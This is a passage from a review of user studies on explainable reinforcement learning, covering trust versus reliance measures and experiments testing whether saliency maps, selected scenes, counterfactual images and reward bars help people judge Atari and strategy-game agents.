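Ana and Ben have the same agreement and switch fractions, but the advice helped Ana and hurt Ben. Two other measures capture this difference. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who was wrong switches to correct advice, which is 80% for Ana and 40% for Ben. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who was right keeps their answer against wrong advice, which is 67% for Ana and zero for Ben. Both measures exclude the 12 junctions where the person agreed with the agent from the start, since that agreement may be a coincidence.

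Raees and Papangelis found these two measures in about ten of the 22 experiments. They also list feature-based explanations, which include saliency maps, among the aids that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but they cite only two experiments for this.

### Why ratings and reliance diverge

A questionnaire would be enough to measure trust if people relied on a system as much as they said they trusted it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Not All Trust is the Same*, with 298 participants playing staff in a university's student support office. Each participant used grades and personal data to predict whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each outcome and was wrong about four students, an accuracy of 73%. Half of the participants also saw a simple feature attribution, which highlighted in green or red the three facts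 that best matched the AI's prediction.

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. In the *one-step* workflow, participants saw it immediately. In the *two-step* workflow, they had to commit to an answer first and could revise that answer after seeing the prediction. At the end, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire.

Reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 both with how often people agreed with the AI and with how often they switched to its answer, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in each behaviour. Spillner and colleagues suggest this is partly because participants whose own judgement happens to match the AI's will often agree with it, whatever they think of it. Participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much as the others.

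*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a more extreme split between trust and reliance. The students interviewed trusted human experts more than AI but relied on the experts less. The paper attributes this to social barriers, since students considered the experts better sources of knowledge but found the AI easier to approach.

The apparent effect of the explanations depended on the workflow. On the questionnaire's five-point scale, participants in the two-step workflow reported more trust with explanations than without (3.34 versus 3.20), while those in the one-step workflow reported less (3.09 versus 3.25). A researcher who tested only one workflow could have concluded that feature attributions raise trust, or that they lower it. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice.

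In Spillner and colleagues' study, the two-step workflow increased overreliance. This was unexpected, because earlier work had recommended the workflow as a way of making people think for themselves, and a 2021 experiment had found that it reduced overreliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which people and AI performed better together with a two-step workflow. Spillner and colleagues think such gains may come from people agreeing more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are. Results on reported trust also differ. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that splits a complex task into several steps and found no significant effect on reported trust.

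Spillner and colleagues simulated the AI and used simple rules to generate the explanations. The highlighted facts therefore couldn't reveal a systematic weakness in the AI, and a saliency map would have to reveal one to calibrate trust. The experiment is better evidence about the measures than about the value of feature attributions. It also involved separate pieces of advice, whereas someone who supervises a game-playing agent watches a continuous run of actions.

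### Questions with a right answer

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings of confidence or understanding show what people think of an explanation but can't establish whether it is useful. Ratings may also vary with the wording of a question and who answers it. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do, using tasks drawn from its intended use. Misleading explanations can also change behaviour, so the tasks need correct answers.

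The simplest task is to predict the agent's next action. It works in almost any game, and the experimenter can get the answer just by running the agent. But participants may guess correctly from the situation alone. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and someone who predicts a left turn may not know why the agent is turning.

Alternatively, participants can name the agent's goal. The experimenter trains several agents in the same game with different rewards, shows an explanation of one agent's decision, and asks which goal it was pursuing. Towers and colleagues later ran this test with Ms. Pac-Man agents. The test covers the agent's long-term behaviour, but it requires training an agent for every goal. A question about the agent's next *sub-goal*, such as reaching a power pill, would fall between these two tests, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to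 establish an agent's true sub-goal. They also propose asking what would have to change on the screen for the agent to act differently.

When a person and an agent work as a team, their joint score is an obvious measure. It is closer to what matters in practice, but a team can score well without using the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take to answer, but warn that these times are very noisy.

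Most of these tasks test a person's mental model of the agent, not their trust in it. A participant might predict every move of a very weak agent and still overestimate its chances of winning, or identify its goal without knowing how well it pursues that goal.

Success at predicting an AI's answers may not carry over to working with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments with 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, participants knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, they judged the meal themselves with the AI's help.

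Buçinca and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation from an AI food classifier. Participants who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients. Participants who made their own judgements trusted it more when it listed ingredients, but they were better at spotting its errors when it showed similar meals. Choosing an explanation by the trust ratings from the second experiment would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worse for catching mistakes. The team had expected the two tasks to give different results, because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answers but can ignore it when making their own decisions. Since the AI was a food classifier, the result is a warning for research on game-playing agents rather than direct evidence about them.

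Finally, an experimenter can ask people how confident they are in each answer and compare their confidence with their accuracy. If people who say they are 80% sure are right 50% of the time, they are overconfident by 30 points. Labels such as "confident" and "very confident" are too imprecise to calculate this gap, but they can show whether accuracy rises with confidence. Comparing confidence with accuracy measures how well people know the limits of their own understanding. This differs from trust in the agent, since someone can be rightly confident that an agent is bad. The comparison is still relevant to trust because a person who has misread a saliency map and is sure of the reading has little reason to look for other evidence.

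Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings alongside the objective tasks. People's opinions may affect whether they adopt an explanation, and a strong but false belief about an agent can leave someone worse off than they would be with no explanation.

### What a sound test needs

To test whether saliency maps calibrate trust, an experimenter needs at least two agents and must know how much they differ in competence. Measuring that difference takes many games. If an agent wins half the time, its measured win rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points over 20 games, but by less than 2 over 1,000.

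Experiments need a comparison group that sees the agents without any explanation. Otherwise, a researcher might credit the maps with what people learned from watching the game. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people can often tell reliable systems from unreliable ones unaided, although in some studies they overtrusted the unreliable systems and undertrusted the reliable ones. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a comparison group for every study and suggest that it could receive a plain description of the agent's next action.

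If each participant sees several agents or explanations, experimenters have to vary the order so that each comes first equally often, because trust carries over from one to the next. In one study that Wischnewski and colleagues cite, people judged a system whose reliability had fallen from 100% to 80% to be less reliable than one that had stayed at 80%. Showing each person only one condition avoids this problem, but people differ a great deal in how readily they trust machines, which then adds noise to the comparison.

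An experiment should also have a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as an agent's success rate, which of two agents is better, or the goal an agent was trained to pursue. Participants should have something to lose, since trust involves risk. Some experiments create a modest risk by paying participants according to how well they perform.

Experiments need more participants to detect smaller effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experiment needs about 64 people in each group. For a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, it needs about 250 in each. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the differences in reported trust between people with and without explanations were roughly that small, but the four groups had only 72 to 78 people each, so the reversal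 between workflows needs replicating.

Few papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents test their explanations on people. Towers and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Milani and colleagues in which 16 of 74 papers included a user study. In the survey's 2022 preprint, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the count was 12 of 49. In a separate 2025 survey with the same main title, it was 55 of 238. The literature has grown quickly, but the share of papers with a user study has stayed between a fifth and a quarter.

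## Choosing the sounder of two agents

In three experiments, people compared two Atari agents, and researchers marked their answers right or wrong. Saliency maps did well in the 2018 experiment, where researchers had planted a flaw in one agent. They did less well in the 2021 experiment, where people had to work out which agent would score more points. In the 2023 experiment, a different kind of explanation improved people's understanding of the agents but not their choices.

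### A Breakout agent that read hints

Greydanus and colleagues built an agent that played well for a bad reason, to test whether saliency maps would reveal that reason. They took a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most likely next move in a few pixels at the top of each frame. They trained a second agent to copy the expert's moves from these frames, so it could do well just by reading the hints. A control agent had the same training but with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games tested.

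The hint-reading agent plays no worse than the other agent as long as the hints are there, but it is less sound because it would presumably play badly without them.

The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. Each student watched a clip of each agent playing Breakout, answered some multiple-choice questions, watched the same clips with saliency maps, and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy. The paper gives percentages, from which the numbers of students follow:

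| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Hint-reading agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The maps increased the number of correct answers by seven. The students also seem to have used the maps as intended. Those who switched generally wrote that they did so because the other agent was attending to "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 21 students said that the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions, and afterwards 21 said that it mainly used the hint pixels. But only 18 chose the control agent, so at least three students recognised that the other agent relied on the hints without concluding that it was less robust.

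The design makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the maps. Every student saw the plain clips first, and no group watched the plain clips twice. Some students may have changed their minds because they had a second look, or because being asked again suggested their first answer was wrong. The comments about green dots make it unlikely that these effects explain the whole gain.

Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and the totals don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure is about 9%.

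The other limitation is that all 31 students judged the same two agents, which surveying more students would not fix. The flaw was also very conspicuous. The hint pixels were present in every frame and have no role in Breakout, so a student didn't need to know anything about good play to see that an agent shouldn't depend on them. Even so, 13 of the 31 students failed to pick the control agent. The Amidar agent that depended on the displayed score is a more realistic case, because the score belongs on the screen and a viewer might not find it odd when the explanation highlights it.

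### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

Someone who checks an agent before using it usually doesn't know what flaw to look for. The best evidence on this comes from image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a cue unrelated to the task. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children below puberty, so that the tag revealed the answer. Their other cues were stripes and a blurred background. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it give the linked answer more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

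They first compared the explanations by computer. When the tester knew about the cue and used images that contained it, feature attribution maps could reveal a visible cue such as the tag, but they worked less well for the blur. A tester who doesn't know about the cue may only look at ordinary images, and on those the maps could not reliably distinguish a flawed classifier from a normal one. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. On images with the cue, the maps also sometimes wrongly suggested that a normal classifier relied on it.

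Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: a feature attribution map, a score for how much the classifier relied on a named concept such as stripes, or a ranking of the training images that had most influenced the answer. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect that the classifier relied on a spurious cue. Among warned participants, the concept scores helped only when the cue was visible, and the feature attribution maps and image rankings did not help at all.

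This result is much worse than Breakout's, although nobody seems to have told the students about the hints. One likely reason is that the hint pixels appeared in every frame, so every map could have revealed them. Another is that the students saw a flawed agent next to a sound one. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to decide whether a classifier was good enough to use, which is closer to judging a single agent with nothing to compare it with. But their study concerned single images, and someone watching an agent can look at thousands of frames.

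*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and argues that some explanations may be effective. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on how well it reveals a spurious cue that the user doesn't know about. The two positions are partly compatible, because an explanation can contain evidence of a flaw that a person doesn't notice.

Specialists can compare agents more systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the saliency of the pixels in each object, such as the paddle in Pong, and averages the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs. This gives a profile of how much an agent relies on each object. The researchers compare the profiles of agents that differ in one respect, such as the learning algorithm or the reward, and track how the profiles change during training. They also test the agents' behaviour, for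 example by changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout, and reproduce the main results with other saliency methods.

With this approach, the researchers found unintended strategies that the reward had encouraged. They also found that an agent in a simulated human body depended too heavily on a redundant sensory channel. But they had controlled comparisons and labelled inputs, which an ordinary viewer lacks. They had to list the objects in advance, so a cue that nobody thought to list would not get its own total. These findings are good evidence that saliency maps can help experts find flaws, but they don't show whether other people would find them.

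### How HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects scenes

Agents can also differ in overall skill rather than in a single flaw. Viewers then need to see them in situations where the difference shows. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents spend thousands of steps eating dots in quiet corridors, where a strong agent and a weak one may look the same. For this reason, Huber and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to select scenes for their strategy summaries.

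The algorithm looks for moments at which a wrong move would be expensive according to the agent's own Q-values. The importance of a state s is the gap between the best action and the second-best:

I(s) = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, second-best action)

A junction where going right is worth 40 points and going left is worth 3 has an importance of 37. An empty corridor where moving on is worth 25 and turning back is worth 24 has an importance of 1, so the summary would include the junction and leave out the corridor.

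An earlier version of the formula used the gap between the best action and the worst, which worked in a simpler Pac-Man with four actions. The Atari version has nine, and some, such as "left" and "up-left", often do the same thing. Two of the three agents were also clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that has rarely tried an action has little basis for estimating its value, so the lowest Q-value could be almost arbitrary. The new formula avoids this problem but may create another. If an agent has learned that "left" and "up-left" are equally good, the gap between them is close to zero, even if every other move would be fatal.

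The most important moments may all look alike, for example all showing Pac-Man next to the same power pill. The algorithm therefore adds diversity, the "DIV" in its name, by going through the states in order of importance and skipping any whose raw pixels are too similar to those of a scene already in the summary. The researchers set the threshold by comparing 1,000 randomly chosen states with one another, so that only about the most similar 3% of pairs would count as duplicates.

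Each summary had five scenes from a recording of 10,000 steps, with a few steps before and after each chosen moment. The algorithm uses the agent's Q-values to select the moments that matter most by the agent's own estimates. If an agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, it may give all its actions there similar values, and the algorithm could then leave out the scene that a viewer most needs to see. In two earlier experiments by Amir and Amir, with 40 and 48 participants, such summaries still helped people pick the better of two Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time.

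### Saliency maps on random and selected scenes

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three agents with different rewards. The regular agent learned from the game's points. The power-pill agent received rewards only for eating power pills. The fear-ghosts agent learned from the game's points but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers used each agent's average score over its recording as the ground truth for which agent was better.

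The participants were 133 people (134 in the preprint) recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one of four kinds of video. The scenes were either chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or drawn at random from the agent's play, and were shown with or without saliency maps in green. All the videos hid the score. Every participant learned the rules, played the game and had to pass a quiz. Those who would see saliency maps also had to pass a quiz about the maps.

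For each of the three pairs of agents, participants chose the one that they would like to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for every correct answer on top of a payment of four dollars. The paper reports some results as numbers of correct choices and others as shares, so the table gives both:

| Scenes | Saliency maps | Correct choices out of 3 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.63 | 54% |
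| Random | Yes | 1.95 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.10 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.13 | 71% |

People who saw random scenes without maps averaged 1.63 correct choices, little better than the 1.5 expected from guessing. Selecting the scenes raised the average to 2.10, a significant improvement (p = 0.014). Adding maps to random scenes instead raised it to 1.95, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). Adding maps to selected scenes made almost no difference (p = 0.307).

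These tests checked only for improvement. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.03 for selecting the scenes and 0.12 for adding maps to random scenes. The result for selecting scenes would still be significant at the 0.05 level, but the evidence for adding maps would look weaker.

The study was too small to rule out either a helpful or a harmful effect of adding maps to selected scenes. Each group had only about 33 people, and the researchers excluded 11 participants from this task because they had not watched the videos properly. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.4 fewer correct choices to about 0.4 more. By comparison, selecting the scenes increased correct choices by 0.47.

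Another part of the experiment suggests that the maps may have done harm. Before comparing the agents, participants chose up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that they thought were most important to each agent's strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for others, and the best possible total over the three agents was 7. With random scenes, the average score was 1.5 without maps and 0.73 with them. With selected scenes, it was 2.5 without maps and 2.55 with them.

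Huber and colleagues report p = 0.965 for the fall from 1.5 to 0.73. This comes from a one-sided test for improvement, so it means only that the data didn't support an improvement. A test for harm would have given about 0.035, and a test for a difference in either direction about 0.07. Nobody predicted the fall and the study made many comparisons, so it may still be due to chance and should count as a possible harm that needs another experiment. The maps mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man, which could explain the fall, because in random scenes that area will often contain ordinary dots, and participants lost points for choosing those.

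Participants made little visible use of the maps. When those in the map groups explained their answers about an agent's strategy, fewer than a third of the explanations mentioned the green highlighting. The share was even lower when they explained their choice between agents. Most people justified their answers by what the agent had done in the video. One participant complained that the green area was hard to see, and the researchers think maps in a moving video may be too much to follow.

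Some participants in the pilot studies who did use the maps misread them. They thought an agent was good when its attention was spread over many parts of the screen, because they assumed it was taking more information into account, when it had not yet learned what was important. This mistake is worse than ignoring the map, because it raises trust in the weaker agent. A person who made it consistently would get worse at telling agents apart as they saw more maps.

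Participants did seem to learn something true from the maps. Among those shown selected scenes, participants who also saw maps described the agents' strategies better, scoring 2.13 on average instead of 1.50, although this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088). They scored higher mainly because they noticed that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. All three agents did that, so noticing it couldn't help anyone choose between them. Huber and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have attended directly to their goals, in which case the map for an agent trained to eat power pills need not highlight the pills.

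Experts may do better with saliency maps. Nineteen participants had taken a course on AI or done research on it, and 17 of them watched the videos for the comparison task. Among those shown selected scenes, the four who saw maps averaged 2.5 correct choices, and the five who did not averaged 1.6. These groups were so small that a single answer from one person would move an average by at least 0.2. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) argues from this study that saliency maps could be a valuable debugging tool for users with AI expertise. That is plausible and fits how researchers already use the maps, but the study had too few experts to establish it.

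### Counterfactual images and the gap between understanding and choice

If saliency maps fail because people can't tell what the highlighted area means, a more explicit explanation might work better. A *counterfactual image* shows how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. Suppose Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest way to a pill in the top right corner. A viewer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the route. If the agent would go straight for the pill in a counterfactual image of the same maze without the ghost, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

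Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, introduced a way to make such images. They first sort recorded screens into groups by the action the agent took. A neural network called the generator then learns to turn a screen from one group into a screen that would belong to another, much as similar networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. Three pressures guide its training:

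- A second network tries to distinguish the generated screens from real ones, which forces the generator to produce realistic screens.
- The second network also learns to predict the agent's actions, and the generator has to produce screens that match the requested action.
- Converting the new screen back must restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The generator learns from the second network's predictions about the agent, so its images may not make the agent itself take the requested action. When the researchers gave the images to the three Pac-Man agents, the agents took that action in 59%, 49% and 46% of cases. With images from an older method by Olson and colleagues, they did so in 28%, 20% and 20%.

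Olson and colleagues had already shown that counterfactual images could help people identify a flawed agent. The flawed agent played Space Invaders but could not see the laser cannon. The images often changed other objects but left the cannon unchanged, so viewers could infer that the agent was ignoring it. As with the hint pixels in Breakout, people only had to notice which object the explanation singled out.

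The 2023 experiment required more. It used three agents with different rewards, and their average results over 50 games were very different:

| Agent | Rewarded for | Average score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's own points, with the most for blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power-pill | Eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghosts | Every step without being caught | 944 | 6,490 |

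The participants, again from Mechanical Turk, saw five still scenes that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected for each agent. The control group saw only the scenes and the agent's actions. The other two groups also had a slider under each scene that gradually changed it into a counterfactual image, made with the old method for one group and the new method for the other. After exclusions, there were 30 people in the control group, 28 in the old-method group and 23 in the new-method group.

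Participants first picked the object that mattered most to each agent, and got a point only if they chose no wrong objects. Out of a possible 3 points, the control group averaged 0.8, the group with the older images 1.18 and the group with the new images 1.65. The group with the new images scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001).

Participants then compared the agents in pairs, choosing which agent should play for them if they wanted a high score and which if they wanted to survive for a long time. The researchers scored five of the six answers, leaving out the survival choice between the blue-ghost and power-pill agents because the two survive for almost equally long. Neither kind of counterfactual image significantly improved these choices. The test for an improvement with the new images gave p = 0.852, so the group that saw them tended, if anything, to do slightly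 worse than the control group.

Participants could see their own descriptions of the agents, along with the same scenes and explanations, during the comparisons, so they hadn't simply forgotten what they had learned. Huber and colleagues think that participants knew too little about the game to predict an agent's results from its strategy. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more points. In this game, the fear-ghosts agent survives about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scores less than half as much. Eating blue ghosts in succession earns 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points, while an ordinary dot earns 10. A participant could correctly identify that one agent avoids ghosts and another chases them, but still choose the wrong one for a high score.

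To help people choose the sounder agent, the explanation would have had to show how well each strategy works. A counterfactual image shows only what would change the agent's next action, and saliency maps don't show how well a strategy works either. People who know the game well can judge this themselves, but others may become more certain of a wrong answer.

The gain in understanding may also be somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactual images, a rule that could not exclude anyone from the control group. Of the 30 people recruited for each group, all 30 remained in the control group but only 23 in the counterfactual group. Those 23 may have been more careful on average, and careful people might do better at the task with or without images. But more careful people should also have chosen better between the agents, and there was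 no sign that they did.

The lack of a detected improvement in choices is not conclusive either. The researchers planned for 28 people per group so that they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. They could easily have missed a moderate improvement. But the same participants showed a clear gain in understanding, so the images must affect choices considerably less than understanding, if at all.

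Huber compares the two studies and finds that neither saliency maps nor counterfactual images improved people's choices beyond what the selected scenes alone achieved. The presentation is probably not the reason, since viewers had to follow the saliency maps in a moving video in the 2021 study but could examine still images at their own pace in this one. The selected scenes have an advantage in this task because they show the agent winning points or losing lives, which viewers can judge without knowing how the agent made its decision.

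## Predicting the agent's next action and describing how it decides

Someone who can foresee an agent's next action can decide in time whether to allow it. For example, a supervisor who expects the Ms. Pac-Man agent to turn towards a ghost can take the joystick before it turns. Several experiments therefore have people predict what an agent will do, or describe how it decides, rather than choose the better of two agents.

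But a person must also know whether the predicted action is good, because a weak agent can be easy to predict. A strong agent, such as a chess program that finds moves a human observer would miss, can be hard to predict.

### Object saliency in Ms. Pac-Man

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, ran an early prediction test with a Ms. Pac-Man agent. They made their maps by occlusion, painting over whole objects instead of patches.

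If the Q-value of the chosen action falls from 40 to 30 when a pellet disappears, the pellet scores 10. If it rises from 40 to 55 when a ghost disappears, the ghost scores −15. The map shows these scores as lighter or darker shades, so a viewer can tell which objects raise the action's value and which lower it.

Forty people at the University of Pittsburgh first did a matching task. In each trial, they watched a five-second clip of play twice, then saw three frames of an object saliency map and judged whether the map came from that clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

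In the prediction task, each clip stopped just before Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half the participants then saw three screenshots from the moments before the choice, and the other half saw the three corresponding maps. Over ten such choices, the map group predicted 58.0% correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. With only 20 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 points in favor of the maps to 6 points in favor of the screenshots.

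The maps replaced the screenshots, so the people who saw them couldn't see the walls or easily tell one kind of object from another. It is mildly encouraging that they did equally well. But a supervisor would normally see the game screen too, and we can't tell from this design how much a map helps when added to the screen.

Results also varied widely between situations, which the averages don't show. In one clip, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some ordinary pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, as a human player might, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down. The map group did significantly better in this clip and one other, and the screenshot group did significantly better in one. Iyer and colleagues suggest that maps may be most useful when an agent's choice looks strange to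 a person, which is also when a supervisor most needs help.

### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

A saliency map shows what an agent's output depended on, but not what the agent expects to gain or lose. *Reward decomposition* shows this by splitting each Q-value into one part for each type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Suppose an agent controls a tank and can attack either a big fort or a small one:

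| Type of reward | Attack the big fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | 60 | 25 |
| Destroying enemy forts | 20 | 100 |
| Damage to its own side | −10 | −30 |
| Q-value | 70 | 95 |

The totals show only that the agent prefers the small fort by 25 points. The parts show that it expects to do less damage and to lose more on its own side, but also to collect the bonus for destroying a fort. An interface can draw the parts as a row of bars for each action.

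The agent must be built from the start to estimate each type of reward separately. The bars show the numbers the agent adds up to choose its action, so they avoid many of the doubts raised about the faithfulness of saliency maps. However, the bars don't show which objects on the screen produced those numbers.

### Fourteen decisions in a strategy game

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps, reward bars and the two together. The researchers wrote their own strategy game so that everyone would face the same few decisions. The agent's tank sits in the middle of a map with four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. When it destroys its target, it moves to a new map with its remaining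 health.

The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half were engineering students, and 78% had played strategy games of this kind for at least ten hours. Each person attended a two-hour laboratory session, with a 20-minute tutorial, and followed the agent through 14 decisions. There were four groups of 30 to 32 people:

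- The control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score.
- The map group also saw saliency maps.
- The bar group saw reward bars instead of maps.
- The combined group saw both.

At each decision, participants saw the game position and clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack. They saw the agent's action and the explanation only after clicking. Each explanation could therefore help only with later decisions, so the test measured whether people had learned something general about the agent.

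The maps in this experiment were unusually easy to interpret. The program changed one property of one object instead of blurring pixels. For example, it turned a friend into an enemy, made a big fort small, or raised and lowered an object's health by 30%. It then measured how much the agent's estimate changed. Five maps showed the importance of health, size, allegiance, tanks, and whether an object was a city or a fort.

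### Describing the agent

After the last decision, participants wrote down how they thought the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for finer observations and deducted a few for misconceptions.

Only the combined group scored clearly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), and the published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points. Anderson and colleagues then pooled the groups to separate the effects of the two explanations. People who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). People who saw maps also tended to score higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

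The paper reports no test of the combined group against the bar group, so the results are not enough to conclude that people need both explanations. The two groups may be about equally good even if only one differs significantly from the control group.

The scoring may also have favoured the bars. The tutorial introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score, and one of the four ideas was that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars, and some of them may have been repeating what they had learned from the display. The idea is correct, but repeating it takes less understanding than working out a strategy.

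The bars also revealed a flaw that was hard to see in the agent's play. The trained agent apparently never attacked its own side when it had another option. Yet its estimates often included a large expected loss from harming friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to the agent's training. After each move, the agent updated its estimate for each type of reward c:

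new Q_c(s, a) = (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [R_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here R_c is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α = 0.1 sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ = 0.9 gives later rewards less weight. During training, the agent chose some actions at random to explore. Suppose it attacks an enemy fort, for which its estimate of harm to friends is −20. The attack harms no friend, so R_c = 0, but the agent then randomly chooses to attack a friendly fort, for which the estimate is −50. The estimate for attacking the enemy fort becomes 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × (−50)) = −22.5, which is lower than before because of the random action that followed. The random actions stopped after training, but the estimates still reflected them.

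Eight people noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, that would happen less than 1% of the time, although the researchers chose this theme from 18 after looking at the answers. The bars made the flaw possible to find, but the other 54 people who saw them did not mention it.

Maps may have helped people notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps, but that split could easily be due to chance.

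### Predicting its moves

Better descriptions of how the agent decides did not come with clearly better predictions of its actions. Accuracy varied widely across decisions, and no group improved during the session. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At others, no group beat the 25% expected from picking a quadrant at random. The map group was the most accurate at five of the 14 decisions, and the two groups with bars, taken together, were also the most accurate at five.

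Reward bars seemed to help participants predict the agent's odd treatment of enemy tanks. The agent ignored tanks unless one was the only enemy left, even when the tank was threatening a friendly city. At one such decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, and many of them expected the agent to protect its ally. Both groups with bars did better than both groups without them at all three decisions involving enemy tanks. The bars were well suited to revealing this behavior because none of the agent's six reward types was for damaging or destroying a tank.

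At three other decisions, the combined group predicted worst and the control group best. In one of them, the agent attacked the weakest enemy. A control participant predicted this for that reason, while someone in the combined group tried to weigh the agent's health and the targets' health and allegiance, and chose the wrong quadrant. Anderson and colleagues attribute the pattern to too much information. Participants' comments support this explanation, but the pattern alone is weak evidence for it. If the four groups were ranked at random each time, the control group would come first and the combined group last at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten.

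The participants' reasons suggest that an explanation can also hinder prediction, as some people may have studied it at the expense of the game. People who had seen bars often predicted the agent's action by first imagining what its bars would look like. They did this more than three times per session on average, compared with once in the map group. The bar group also referred to the current position less often than any other group.

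### The cost of more explanation

Participants also used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, to rate how demanding the session was. The two groups with reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than the map group, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007).

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a shorter report on the same experiment, shows that the combined group was also slow. At every decision, it took longer than the extra time people spent on maps alone plus the extra time others spent on bars alone would predict. People in the combined group ran out of time 17 times, in about 4% of their decisions, compared with ten times, in under 1% of decisions, for the other three groups together.

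This drawback may have come from the number of maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation. The map group saw one row of maps, for the action the agent chose, but the combined group could look through four. The same difference makes it harder to say why the combined group wrote the best descriptions.

Anderson and colleagues recommend giving people explanations on request. That would spare them explanations of easy decisions, but it relies on people noticing when they need help. At the decisions about enemy tanks, many people had a sensible reason for their wrong prediction, so they might not have asked for an explanation.

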